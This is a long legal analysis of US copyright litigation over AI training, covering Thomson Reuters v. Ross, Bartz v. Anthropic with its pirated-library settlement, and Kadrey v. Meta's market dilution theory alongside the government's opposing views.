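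Bibas found that the second fair use factor favored Ross because headnotes are less creative than novels, and that the third did because Ross had not made any headnotes available to the public. He found that the first and fourth factors favored Thomson Reuters, and he treated those as the most important.

### Liability without a copy in the output

Ross lost even though it copied only a few thousand short summaries and showed the public none of them. That result looks odd beside Google Books, in which Google won after copying whole books and showing the public snippets of them.

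The ruling also treats the tool very differently from a person. A law librarian could spend ten years reading headnotes and then start a business pointing lawyers to the right opinions without infringing copyright, even if all her clients used to subscribe to Westlaw. Ross's tool provided much the same service, but Ross had to copy the headnotes to train it.

The best defence of the ruling is that courts compare what the copier sells with what the owner sells. Google's book search led readers to books, and few people would use snippets instead of buying one. Ross wanted lawyers to stop paying for Westlaw. If a rival could train a competing tool on copies of the editors' work and take the publisher's customers, the publisher would have less reason to employ editors. Bibas wrote that the builders of good research tools "earn the right to be paid accordingly".

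That phrase fits poorly with *Feist*, in which Rural got no reward for the work of gathering its listings. Unlike a telephone listing, a headnote contains some original wording, but protecting that wording gives its owner some control over a use in which nobody reads it.

It is also doubtful that the copying itself did much harm. The lawyers who left Westlaw did so because Ross's search was good enough, and they would have left even if LegalEase had written every question from scratch. The headnotes gave Ross a quicker and probably cheaper way to get started. In copyright cases, courts normally ask whether a copy replaces the original, and nobody could have used Ross's data in place of a headnote. Thomson Reuters can answer that the work at stake was Westlaw as a whole, including the headnotes that help lawyers search it, and that Ross aimed to replace it.

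Bibas found a second harm, to the potential market for data to train legal AI. He thought it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever used its headnotes this way, because Ross had the burden of showing that there was no such market to damage. This argument is partly circular, because developers will pay for a training licence only if the law requires one, so a court that counts the lost fee as harm has already assumed much of the answer. Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence.

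On the other side, the Authors Alliance warned in an earlier brief that Bibas's reasoning could inhibit artists who sketch famous paintings to learn from them and researchers who copy documents to extract facts, according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company’s Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025). That seems overstated, because Ross's commercial rivalry with Thomson Reuters was central to both rulings, and an art student who copies a painting in a museum is not building a product to sell to the museum's customers.

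### The building codes

Five months before it ruled against Ross, the same court accepted a fair use argument from UpCodes, a company that puts building codes online. The case was *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes*, decided on 7 April 2026, and the plaintiff was a private body that writes technical standards. Governments often make such standards part of the law by referring to them in a building code, and UpCodes had copied and published standards that became law in this way.

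On 27 April, the Third Circuit gave each side in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) two weeks and up to seven pages to explain what effect, if any, the ruling had on Ross's appeal.

The two results are consistent if the question is what the public needs to read, though they seem reversed at first because UpCodes showed readers the protected text and Ross did not. A builder must obey the exact words of a standard that has become law, and might be fined for relying on a paraphrase. The merger doctrine also supports allowing people to copy such a standard, because there is only one accurate way to quote a law. In 2002 another federal appeals court relied partly on merger when it held that anyone could copy a private model building code as the law of the towns that had adopted it.

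Headnotes are not binding, and lawyers should not cite them in place of the opinions, which contain the law and which Ross already had. So the public's claim to the text is much weaker in Ross's case. But Ross wanted to use the headnotes to help people find the opinions, not to publish them, and *UpCodes* shows that access to the law can count heavily in favour of a commercial copier.

### A judge who changed his mind

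The case also shows how hard fair use can be to predict. Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, first ruled on originality and fair use in September 2023, when he refused to decide either without a jury. He thought then that a headnote's originality depended on how much it overlapped with the opinion, and that Ross might have created a new kind of research platform that served a different purpose from Westlaw.

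As the August 2024 trial approached, Judge Bibas studied the material more closely, postponed the trial and asked for new arguments. In February 2025 he decided both questions for Thomson Reuters without a jury. He now thought that the headnotes' overlap with judicial opinions did not settle whether they were original, that the cases about copying code did not apply, and that Ross had plainly meant to replace Westlaw. "Wisdom does not always find me," he wrote, so he tried to embrace it even when it came late.

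His first ruling held only that a reasonable jury could accept Ross's defence, not that Ross had won. His second held that no reasonable jury could, on largely the same record. No new Supreme Court decision explains the change, because *Warhol* had come out four months before his first opinion. A judge may revise such a ruling until the case ends, and it is better to correct a mistake before a trial than after one. The appeals court also agreed with his second view.

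But a start-up has to decide whether to copy before any judge has ruled. If an experienced judge could reach two different conclusions on the same facts in 17 months, Ross's founders could hardly have known the answer when they hired LegalEase. The outcome also made little practical difference to their business, because Ross had closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, more than two years before anyone ruled on its defence.

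### Generative AI and the Supreme Court

Bibas noted that only non-generative AI was before him, and the appeals court was similarly careful. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers still expected parties in other AI cases to test the appeals court's reasoning almost immediately. The ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. Most of the large lawsuits over generative AI are in California and New York, where judges can choose whether to follow it.

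The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomes the court's approach. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) writes for the group that the court's fair use reasoning also threatens developers of generative systems. He has a point about one of the developers' main arguments, that they copy works only to train a model and the public never sees those copies. The Third Circuit gave that argument little weight when the finished product competed with the source of the training material. A company that trained a generative legal assistant on headnotes and sold it to Westlaw's customers would probably be in a worse position than Ross, since its product might also write its own summaries.

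The argument is weaker against a general chatbot. Its developer may train on a gardening book without selling anything most readers would regard as a replacement for it, and a model that can write a poem or fix a spreadsheet has a much broader purpose than the book. Ross also trained on material from one rival that had refused it a licence, while the developer of a large language model copies from millions of authors. The Third Circuit did not have to decide how much these differences matter. Trial judges in California accepted fair use defences for training language models in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, though they disagreed about market harm.

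In October, Ross told the court that it would ask all the judges to rehear the case, calling the decision "the first appellate case to address" the issue, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). The court gave it until 3 November to file. Ross argued in its petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

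*AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December and that Ross now plans to go to the Supreme Court. Ross's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, said the ruling exposed AI developers to severe liability. The justices take only a small fraction of the cases brought to them and may prefer to wait for an appeal about generative AI.

If they decline, the case goes back to Delaware, because the appeal covered only originality and fair use. A jury may still have to decide which of the 2,243 copyrights had expired, whether Ross infringed the thousands of other headnotes, and whether it used Westlaw's index of legal topics. Thomson Reuters must also choose whether to sue over the headnotes as individual works or over Westlaw as a single compilation. That choice could affect damages considerably, since US law sets statutory damages for each work.

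## Bartz v. Anthropic: scanned books and pirated books

Fifteen months before the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, a judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic could train its AI models on whole novels without asking the novelists. Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion because it had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in August 2024. In his *Order on Fair Use*, issued on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic had collected its books.

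In early 2021 Ben Mann, an Anthropic cofounder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought books, but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". It later grew wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, but kept the files.

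In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of print books instead, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The scans and the pirated files went into one central library, and engineers copied selections from it to train different models.

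Anthropic asked Alsup to treat all of this as a single use, training, and to find that every step was fair use. Instead, he followed the Supreme Court's method in *Warhol* and judged three uses separately.

### Training, and the schoolchildren

Alsup held that training was fair use. He called it "quintessentially transformative" because the models learned statistical patterns from the books to write new text. The authors argued that they should be able to charge for the use of their books to train a model, just as they could for their use to teach a person to write. Alsup replied that they could charge for neither. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but nobody pays again each time they remember or draw on it. He distinguished the trial ruling against Ross because Ross had copied from a search tool to build a competing one.

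The second factor favoured the authors because Anthropic had chosen their books for the quality of the writing. On the third, the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, and Alsup found that it was, since a model needs billions of words. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none, by spending more on staff writers and computing. He also assumed that the finished models had memorised many of the books almost word for word. This did not affect the outcome because Anthropic had put filters between the model and its customers, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given anyone a copy. He wrote that the case would be different if Claude had done so.

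On the fourth factor, the authors predicted an explosion of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed they were right, but compared their complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same effect. He wrote that copyright does not protect authors against competition. He also assumed that a market in training licences could develop, but held that the authors had no right to it. Judge Bibas had counted the loss of such a market against Ross.

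The Copyright Alliance called the comparison "absurd" in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, because generative AI works at a speed and scale that no pupil can match. Vincent Chhabria, another judge of the same court, also criticised the comparison two days after the ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

The comparison is sound about the kind of harm, because a rival novel that borrows only technique and style infringes nothing, whether a former pupil or a model wrote it. It is much weaker about the amount of harm, which matters under the fourth fair use factor. A school produces a few professional writers in a generation, while one model can help millions of people at once. Children also learn to write without making copies that count under copyright law, whereas Anthropic copied each book so many times that it considered even estimating the number impractical.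 So the comparison cannot show that training needs no fair use defence, though it may help that defence succeed.

### Why it helped to destroy the paper

Anthropic argued that scanning was part of training, but Alsup found it fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had bought each paper book and was entitled to keep it. The scan replaced the paper copy, so the number of copies stayed the same, and nobody outside the company received one. He compared this to putting journals on microfilm to save space and recording a television programme to watch later. The authors might have sold Anthropic digital editions at a higher price, but he held that copyright gives them no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

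Anthropic improved its legal position by destroying the paper books after scanning them, which seems perverse because copyright exists partly to get books to readers. But if Anthropic had sold the paper books instead, each purchase would have become two copies, one on its servers and one with a buyer who might otherwise have bought a new copy. Destroying the paper books prevented this. Storing them in a warehouse would have too, at greater cost, but giving them to a school would not.

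Alsup did not say that the scans would have been unlawful if Anthropic had kept the paper copies. Google's scans were fair use even though the originals stayed on library shelves. But a careful lawyer would now advise destroying the originals, and the practice has drawn political attention. An August 2026 Axios report, cited in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), described a call for the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI firms for destroying books. Readers lose little when a common paperback is destroyed, but the loss of a scarce one could be serious.

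Alsup's description of the format change as "transformative" is also a stretch. A scanned book serves the same purpose as the paper one, only more conveniently, and *Warhol* made it harder to justify a use that shares the original's purpose. A stronger reason for his conclusion is that Anthropic had paid for one copy and still had only one after scanning.

### The pirated library

All four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic never trained on some of the books and kept others after deciding not to train on them again, so Alsup treated building a permanent, general-purpose library as a separate use. Anthropic could have bought the books, so the downloads displaced sales "copy for copy".

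Alsup relied partly on a concession by Anthropic's lawyer, who agreed at the hearing that a person can't take any textbook she wants just because she has a research purpose, since that would destroy academic publishing. Alsup thought Anthropic was asking for much the same privilege.

Anthropic had two better arguments. It argued first that courts had excused intermediate copies made on the way to a fair use, as in *Sega v. Accolade*. But Accolade had bought the game cartridges before copying their code. Anthropic also argued that it could have got the books without paying the authors, by borrowing them from a library, as Google did, or by buying them second-hand. Alsup answered that it had not done so.

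He added that he doubted whether anyone could justify downloading a pirated book that was for sale, even someone who trained on it at once and then deleted it. In a widely quoted sentence, he called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", but he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule. In Senate testimony the following month, Lee (2025), a law professor, disagreed with the suggestion and called it dicta, meaning a remark that the decision did not depend on. So the order does not settle whether a developer infringes copyright by downloading pirated books, training on them and then deleting them.

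### One novel, two outcomes

Anthropic downloaded pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, and later bought it in print and scanned it. Under Alsup's order, the scan was fair use but the pirated copies were not. Buying the book did not excuse the earlier downloads, although Alsup said it might reduce the damages.

Judge Alsup excused the copies Anthropic made for training, and he did not limit that ruling to copies made from bought books. He refused to excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic kept in its library. People often summarise the ruling inaccurately as saying that training on bought books is lawful and training on pirated books is not. The odd result is that two companies could train the same model on the same text and sell the same product, and only the one that took the text from LibGen would owe anything.

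This principle is familiar outside copyright. A critic who steals a novel from a shop may publish her review, but the review does not excuse the theft. If a worthwhile purpose excused it, anyone with such a purpose could stop paying for books, including people who only want to read them. The rule is also easy to obey, since Anthropic did so from 2024.

Authors can object that if Claude draws readers away from Bartz, it does so whether it learned from a bought copy or a pirated one. The ruling gives her a claim for the download, which lost her at most one sale, but no claim for the competition she sued about. Even the lost sale is doubtful, because Anthropic bought many of its books second-hand. Authors earn nothing directly from second-hand sales, so the lawful purchases often paid them no more than the pirated downloads did. One reply is that somebody paid for each used copy when it was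 new, and that buying used books by the million supports demand for new ones, but this benefit is hard to trace to any particular author.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated books, although it told the court that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections had been in the training data of any model it released commercially. It owed nothing for the scanned books it had used for training.

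### What each pirated book could cost

An owner who wins a copyright case can ask for her actual losses and the infringer's profits from the copying. For one pirated novel, the loss may be the price of a paperback. She can instead choose statutory damages, which the court or jury ordinarily sets between $750 and $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing. Because the award is per work, Bartz could claim only once for *The Herd*, although Anthropic had five pirated copies.

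The settlement covered 482,460 works. The right-hand column below shows a deliberately extreme case, in which each of the seven million pirated files is a separate work whose owner could make a claim.

| Award per work | 482,460 works | Seven million files |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (innocent) | $96 million | $1.4 billion |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million | $5.25 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion | $210 billion |
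| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $72.4 billion | $1.05 trillion |

The $1.5 billion comes to about $3,100 for each work in the settlement, roughly four times the ordinary statutory minimum and 2% of the wilful maximum. Spread over seven million files, it would be about $214 each. The seven-million column overstates the real risk because the files included many duplicates and many books that did not qualify for statutory damages.

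Congress set these sums because losses are often hard to prove and small awards would not deter infringement. They make sense for a bar that plays a few songs without a licence. But when they are multiplied by the number of works in a pirate library, the total is unrelated to the authors' losses, and courts have questioned whether awards on that scale to a large class would be constitutional.

### Why Anthropic settled

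The three authors had six books among the pirated files. At the maximum damages for wilful infringement, Anthropic would have owed them $900,000. The potential damages became far larger only in July 2025, when Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of a class of everyone in the same position. His *Order on Class Certification* quoted messages that would have looked bad to a jury. When a founder saw that PiLiMi was ready to download, he wrote to colleagues, "[J]ust in time!", and one replied, "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate site that PiLiMi had copied.

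Ordinarily, Anthropic could have appealed the ruling on the pirated library only after a trial on damages. By then it might have faced a judgment larger than it could pay, and it might have had to post security during the appeal. It asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification order immediately. Both sides had submitted their arguments on that request, but the court had not ruled when the parties agreed to settle in August 2025.

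The authors had reasons to settle too. Alsup had written that they had a strong case on the downloads but that success at trial was not assured, and the Ninth Circuit could have broken up the class. Settling ended their chance to appeal the ruling on training. According to Silicon Canals, developers constantly cite that ruling, which still stands but binds no court outside the case.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval to the settlement on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic must pay the full $1.5 billion, with no refund of unclaimed money, and must destroy the pirated files of the works covered. The owners give up claims over the downloading and training before 25 August 2025 but keep any claims over Claude's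 outputs and later conduct. One objector asked the judge to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books, but she said the settlement could not provide that.

Several appeals followed. Two law firms were contesting their exclusion from the fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, and a class member filed a late appeal about the terms. In September the two sides agreed that the settlement had taken effect, assuming that no late appeal could go ahead, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026). The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November 2026. The rest will follow Anthropic's last instalment, due in September 2027.

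### Who was paid

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN, and it had to be in the LibGen or PiLiMi files that Anthropic downloaded. Its owner also had to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The last condition follows the Copyright Act, which generally denies statutory damages to owners who register only after the infringement begins.

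The settlement therefore excludes unregistered books, even though Anthropic treated them the same way as registered ones. Owners filed claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation that each work should bring about $3,127 after fees and costs. The owner of an unregistered book can still sue separately, but without statutory damages the claim may be worth little more than the cover price, and a lawyer is unlikely to take it.

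Authors often leave registration to their publishers. One author quoted by Writer Beware said that a publisher had failed to register three of their books and would now take half the money for the two it had registered. An even split is the default for most books still under a publishing contract. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million. The registration requirement is especially hard on foreign owners, because most countries don't require registration. Several Italian publishers asked the judge to widen the class, but she refused.

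The argument for the rule is that the prospect of statutory damages encourages owners to register, which creates a public record of who owns what. That record was useful here because it let the court identify nearly half a million books and their probable owners, and presume that the copyrights were valid. But an author whose publisher forgot to file the form learns of the incentive too late to respond to it. The result does little to reward creative work, and the amount she loses has nothing to do with what Anthropic did to her.

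### Piracy claims since the ruling

About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, according to Writer Beware. They include the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, whom the judge allowed to leave after the deadline because she had suffered a stroke and had received no Spanish translation of the notice. The owners who left on time held 1,802 works. If courts awarded the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement on each of those works, the total would be about $270 million.

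Alsup's distinction between training and acquisition has also shaped lawsuits against other developers. In New York, authors suing OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to rule that downloading their books from LibGen was not fair use, whatever he decides about training. OpenAI (2026) argued in its own motion that the purpose of its use strongly favoured fair use. The US government has filed a statement supporting OpenAI on training, but *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*, a note by the law firm Revera, points out that the statement does not address whether a developer must acquire its data lawfully.

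Outside groups have offered Stein two ways to avoid Alsup's split. Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, argues that taking material from "unsavory sources" is not a separate use at all. He thinks it matters only to the fourth factor, so a court would weigh the harm from the download together with everything else. That would remove most of the oddity, but it might excuse a developer that pirated every book it used, if the training was transformative enough and the lost sales were few. That result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's concession about the textbook.

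The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. If that extends to the training itself, the same training would be lawful or unlawful depending on where the files came from, a result people often wrongly attribute to Alsup. The harm to authors from a model's output would be the same in both cases, so the rule would punish the developer's conduct. Alsup's ruling at least ties liability to the download.

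The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has raised a different objection in *In re Mosaic*, another lawsuit over AI training. EFF (2026) argues that making fair use depend on where data came from would undermine established law. Such a rule would also favour large companies. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning books, which few university laboratories or start-ups could afford. But this cost is a reason to make lawful access cheaper, through libraries for example, more than a reason to grant a right to use pirate sites. In Meta's case, another judge has taken a different approach to downloading.

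## Kadrey v. Meta and the OpenAI litigation: harm from works that copy nothing

Two days after Judge Alsup's order, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, also ruled that a developer had made fair use of books to train its models, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). But he expected developers to lose most such cases. He wrote that Meta had won only because the authors suing it "made the wrong arguments". He thought they should have argued that AI models could flood the market with competing works, even if those works copied nothing from the authors' books.

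Thirteen authors brought the case, among them the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. Meta had trained its Llama language models on their books. It first tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers mostly did not hold the right to license books for AI training, which stayed with individual authors, and only one publisher quoted a price. Meta had already downloaded LibGen, the pirate library that Anthropic also used, to test whether its books would help. In spring 2023, after the question reached the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on them. The pirated collections it downloaded held at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

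The plaintiffs claimed two kinds of harm, and Chhabria rejected both. They said that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. They also said that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria answered that the owner in any fair use case loses the fee for the disputed use, so counting that loss would decide every case for the owner.

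### How market dilution is supposed to work

The theory that Chhabria preferred starts from copyright's purpose of giving people an incentive to create. A language model can produce a book in a tiny fraction of the time a person needs. People will sell such books alongside human-written ones or give them away. Some readers will choose them, and others will never find the human-written books among so many. Authors will earn less, and fewer people will write. Because training on copyrighted books makes the model write better, the developer's copying helped to cause the loss.

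Chhabria expected the harm from AI-generated works to vary among authors. He thought Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not. Gardening guides, news articles and typical romance or spy novels also looked vulnerable. Memoirs looked safer because people read them for the person who wrote them. AI-generated books would have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

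He added that language models would exist even if nobody had trained them on copyrighted books, and that a model trained only on public domain books could still write gardening guides. The relevant harm is therefore limited to the difference between the actual market and the market that would exist if developers had trained only on text other than copyrighted books.

Meta objected that only infringing output should count, and that competition from other works is legitimate. It cited *Sega v. Accolade*, in which Accolade's games competed with Sega's. Chhabria replied that Accolade's games gained nothing from the creative expression in Sega's code, whereas a language model gains a great deal from the expression in novels. Meta also pointed out that dilution had never decided a fair use case. He answered that earlier copiers had made a single competing work or a search tool, not something that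 could generate millions of works.

### What the authors did not prove

The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment. One of their experts referred briefly to reports of AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". To find harm on that evidence, Chhabria would have had to infer five things:

1. that Llama in particular, and not just some language model, could write such books;
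2. that people would use it to do so;
3. that readers would buy the results instead of books by human authors;
4. that they would buy them instead of these thirteen authors' books;
5. that Llama wrote them meaningfully better because Meta had trained it on copyrighted books.

Meta had to prove its defence, so it could not win merely because the authors had little evidence. Its expert testified that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books, or of other books in the training data, at least in the period shortly afterwards. The authors had no figures to counter this, so Chhabria decided the fourth factor for Meta, though he admitted that the conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality". The authors hoped to represent every owner whose works Meta had used to train Llama, but Chhabria had not certified that class, so the ruling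 binds only the thirteen authors.

Because Meta won, everything Chhabria wrote in favour of the dilution theory is dicta. Later judges do not have to follow it, and one who rejects the theory could rule against another author.

### The schoolchildren again

Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". He said teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that one person could use to generate countless competing books. He thought Alsup had used the comparison to dismiss the most important of the four fair use factors.

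But the scale of the technology had also helped Meta. When Chhabria considered whether the use was transformative, he imagined a professor who copies a book for a student. That copy helps one person, whereas Llama can help anyone who uses it to write, which could multiply creative expression enormously. So the same capacity counted for Meta under the first factor and might have counted against it under the fourth, since the public can gain from a tool that impoverishes authors. The outcome therefore depends on how a judge weighs the two factors, and Chhabria offered little guidance beyond saying that authors must win "decisively" on the fourth when a use is as transformative as this one.

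Judge Chhabria rejected the argument that a ruling for authors would halt AI development, calling it "ridiculous". A developer without a fair use defence can buy a licence, and Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

### The download and the upload

Alsup had treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use and refused to excuse it, but Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose. Since that purpose was training, and the training was transformative, the downloads were fair use too. He thought calling them piracy begged the question, because the point of the fair use analysis is to decide whether the copying was unlawful. A researcher who downloaded books from a pirate site to write about pirate sites would almost certainly have a good defence.

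*Kadrey* and *Bartz* thus gave opposite answers about files from the same pirate library, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion while Meta owed nothing for its downloads. The results differed partly because Anthropic kept a permanent library that included books it never trained on, while Chhabria found that Meta had downloaded its books to train on them or to test whether they were worth training on. He also said the source would matter if Meta's downloads had supported the pirate sites, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this.

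One claim over the downloading survived. Meta had used BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another and, by default, upload pieces to others. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the uploading after a download finished, but apparently not during it. The authors say Meta must have uploaded at least some of what it took. Meta says nobody has shown it uploaded any of their books. Neither side had asked for judgment on this point, so Chhabria left it for later.

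Meta could therefore copy whole books without paying and still be liable for distributing fragments of them to strangers in the process. This is because copying and distribution are separate rights, and sending pieces of a novel to other people does nothing to train a model.

### Lawful competition that counts against the copier

Suppose a publisher buys 500 romance novels, gives them to 100 writers to study, and publishes 1,000 cheap romances a year. If the new books copy no protected expression, the original authors have no claim, however many sales they lose. Now suppose a developer trains a model on the same 500 novels, and its customers publish 1,000 romances that also copy nothing. An original author who sued over any one of these books would lose. But under the dilution theory, the books taken together may make the training unlawful.

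In the theory's defence, the developer made copies and the publisher did not. The developer must therefore rely on fair use, and a court deciding that question may consider what the copies led to. The competing romances can weigh against fair use even though they are lawful themselves.

The harder criticism is that the theory compensates the wrong people. The next Agatha Christie, if she is unpublished, owns no copyright to sue on. A romance writer whose books were not in the training data gets nothing, though she loses the same sales to AI-generated books as a writer whose books were. A famous novelist whose sales never fell might collect a licence fee. And a developer that trained only on licensed and public domain text could flood the market without owing anyone else anything. In his brief in the OpenAI litigation, Sag similarly argues that individual rights are a poor fit for collective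 harms of this kind. Chhabria had taken the distinction between direct and indirect substitution from one of Sag's articles but rejected its conclusion that only infringing output matters. Sag now accepts that indirect substitution may sometimes count.

The theory looks even odder given the human authorship requirement. If the courts and the Copyright Office are right about authorship, nobody owns a novel that a model wrote from a short prompt, yet the law would treat such novels as a source of harm to copyrighted ones. Public domain books have always competed with new ones, and a living romance novelist has no legal complaint when people read *Pride and Prejudice* for free. The difference is that Jane Austen finished only six novels and didn't copy the living novelist's work to write them, while a model trained on that work can keep producing new novels.

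The lack of copyright in AI-generated books may either increase or reduce dilution. The books can spread faster because anyone may repost them, but a publisher has less reason to edit and promote a novel that a rival may reprint the next day. Refusing copyright to AI output already gives human authors some protection in this way. A court measuring dilution ought to take that into account, while allowing for sellers who conceal how they made their books.

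### The words of the fourth factor

Section 107 directs courts to consider "the effect of the use" on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". Both sides of the argument can find support in that wording.

The statute's use of the word "effect" favours the theory, and the U.S. Copyright Office argued in its May 2025 report that any effect on the potential market is covered. But the Supreme Court has held that a parody or a savage review may destroy demand for a work without causing harm that copyright law recognises, so the Office's reading can't be entirely right. The harm has to come from a substitute. Chhabria answers that a reader who buys an AI-generated romance instead of a human author's has accepted a substitute, even if the two books share no sentences.

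The words "the copyrighted work" favour the critics, because they refer to a particular work and not to a genre. Chhabria accordingly asked about the plaintiffs' own books. This focus on particular books makes the theory very hard to prove, since a flood of romances may cut the sales of each of 5,000 authors by an amount too small for any of them to measure. But courts also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, which makes a small individual loss matter more.

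The phrase "of the use" raises the most difficult question, because it is unclear whether a model's output is an effect of its training.

### Two parts of the government disagree

The Copyright Office's report accepted the dilution theory while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". The Office reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model learned from. It was also concerned about imitations of a creator's style, which copyright does not protect, and about royalty pools. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of money among songs by number of plays, so every play of a generated song reduces what other musicians receive. The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning, because a student cannot rely on fair use to copy every book in the library and a model can create "at superhuman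 speed and scale".

The Justice Department took the opposite view in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September 2026 in the lawsuits against OpenAI. It called Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed" and the Copyright Office's reasoning "threadbare". The filing appeared to be the US government's first intervention in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), and the judge does not have to follow it.

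It mainly argues that Chhabria merged two uses, training and output. Training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot replace a work. Output may replace a work, but it harms the owner in the relevant sense only if it is substantially similar to that work. A genre is an unprotected idea, so copyright does not guard against losing sales to another book in the same genre. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, similarly calls the dilution theory new and untested, and argues that helping people make new works makes training more transformative.

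The Department illustrated the danger with Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It claimed that by Chhabria's logic, she should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published. This overstates Chhabria's position, because the copies at issue would be the ones she typed, not her later books, and one writer's output could not have flooded the market for Hemingway's work. But the example shows that the theory has no threshold for when ordinary competition becomes too much.

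The Department was also inconsistent about output. It said that harm from a model's future output was "simply not relevant" to training, but counted the benefits of that output, such as help with writing stories and songs, in favour of training. If training and output are separate uses, a court assessing training should ignore both the harm and the benefit of output. Courts have usually judged intermediate copies by their purpose. The judges in the Google Books case considered the search tool that the scans made possible, and the Third Circuit considered the product that Ross built with its copies. It is hard to see why a court should consider the results of copying only when they help the copier's case.

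The policy argument is stronger. The Department warned that licence fees would entrench the largest technology companies, which alone could afford them, and would mostly benefit old media companies with large archives. Chhabria's reply to Meta, that developers will pay, is less convincing when the developer is a start-up. Legislatures can address this problem through licensing systems, which a judge in a single lawsuit cannot create.

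### What anyone has measured

The dilution theory is about sales, but the filings and reports contain few numbers. The only measurement of book sales in Chhabria's order comes from Meta's expert, and it is a weak test of the theory. It covered a short period and one company's model, and several of the authors were famous, so the theory would predict little effect on their sales.

A better study would be hard to design. Comparing books in the training data with similar books outside it might show no difference even if dilution were severe, because AI-generated romances compete with both groups equally. Chhabria's own test requires comparing today's market with an unobservable one in which developers had trained on other text. A researcher could train two models, one with copyrighted books and one without, and see which model's stories readers would pay for, but that would help with only one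 of the five inferences.

In music, the Copyright Office pointed to a man whom prosecutors accused of collecting more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. If the charge is true, he took money from other musicians, but fake plays are not evidence of what listeners prefer. Record companies suing Suno, a music generator, alleged that some of its songs had drawn more than two million streams. That figure is more relevant, although it does not show how many plays human musicians lost. For images, the Office cited the surge of AI pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio and suggested that they could undermine the studio's licensing, but it gave no figure for lost licences.

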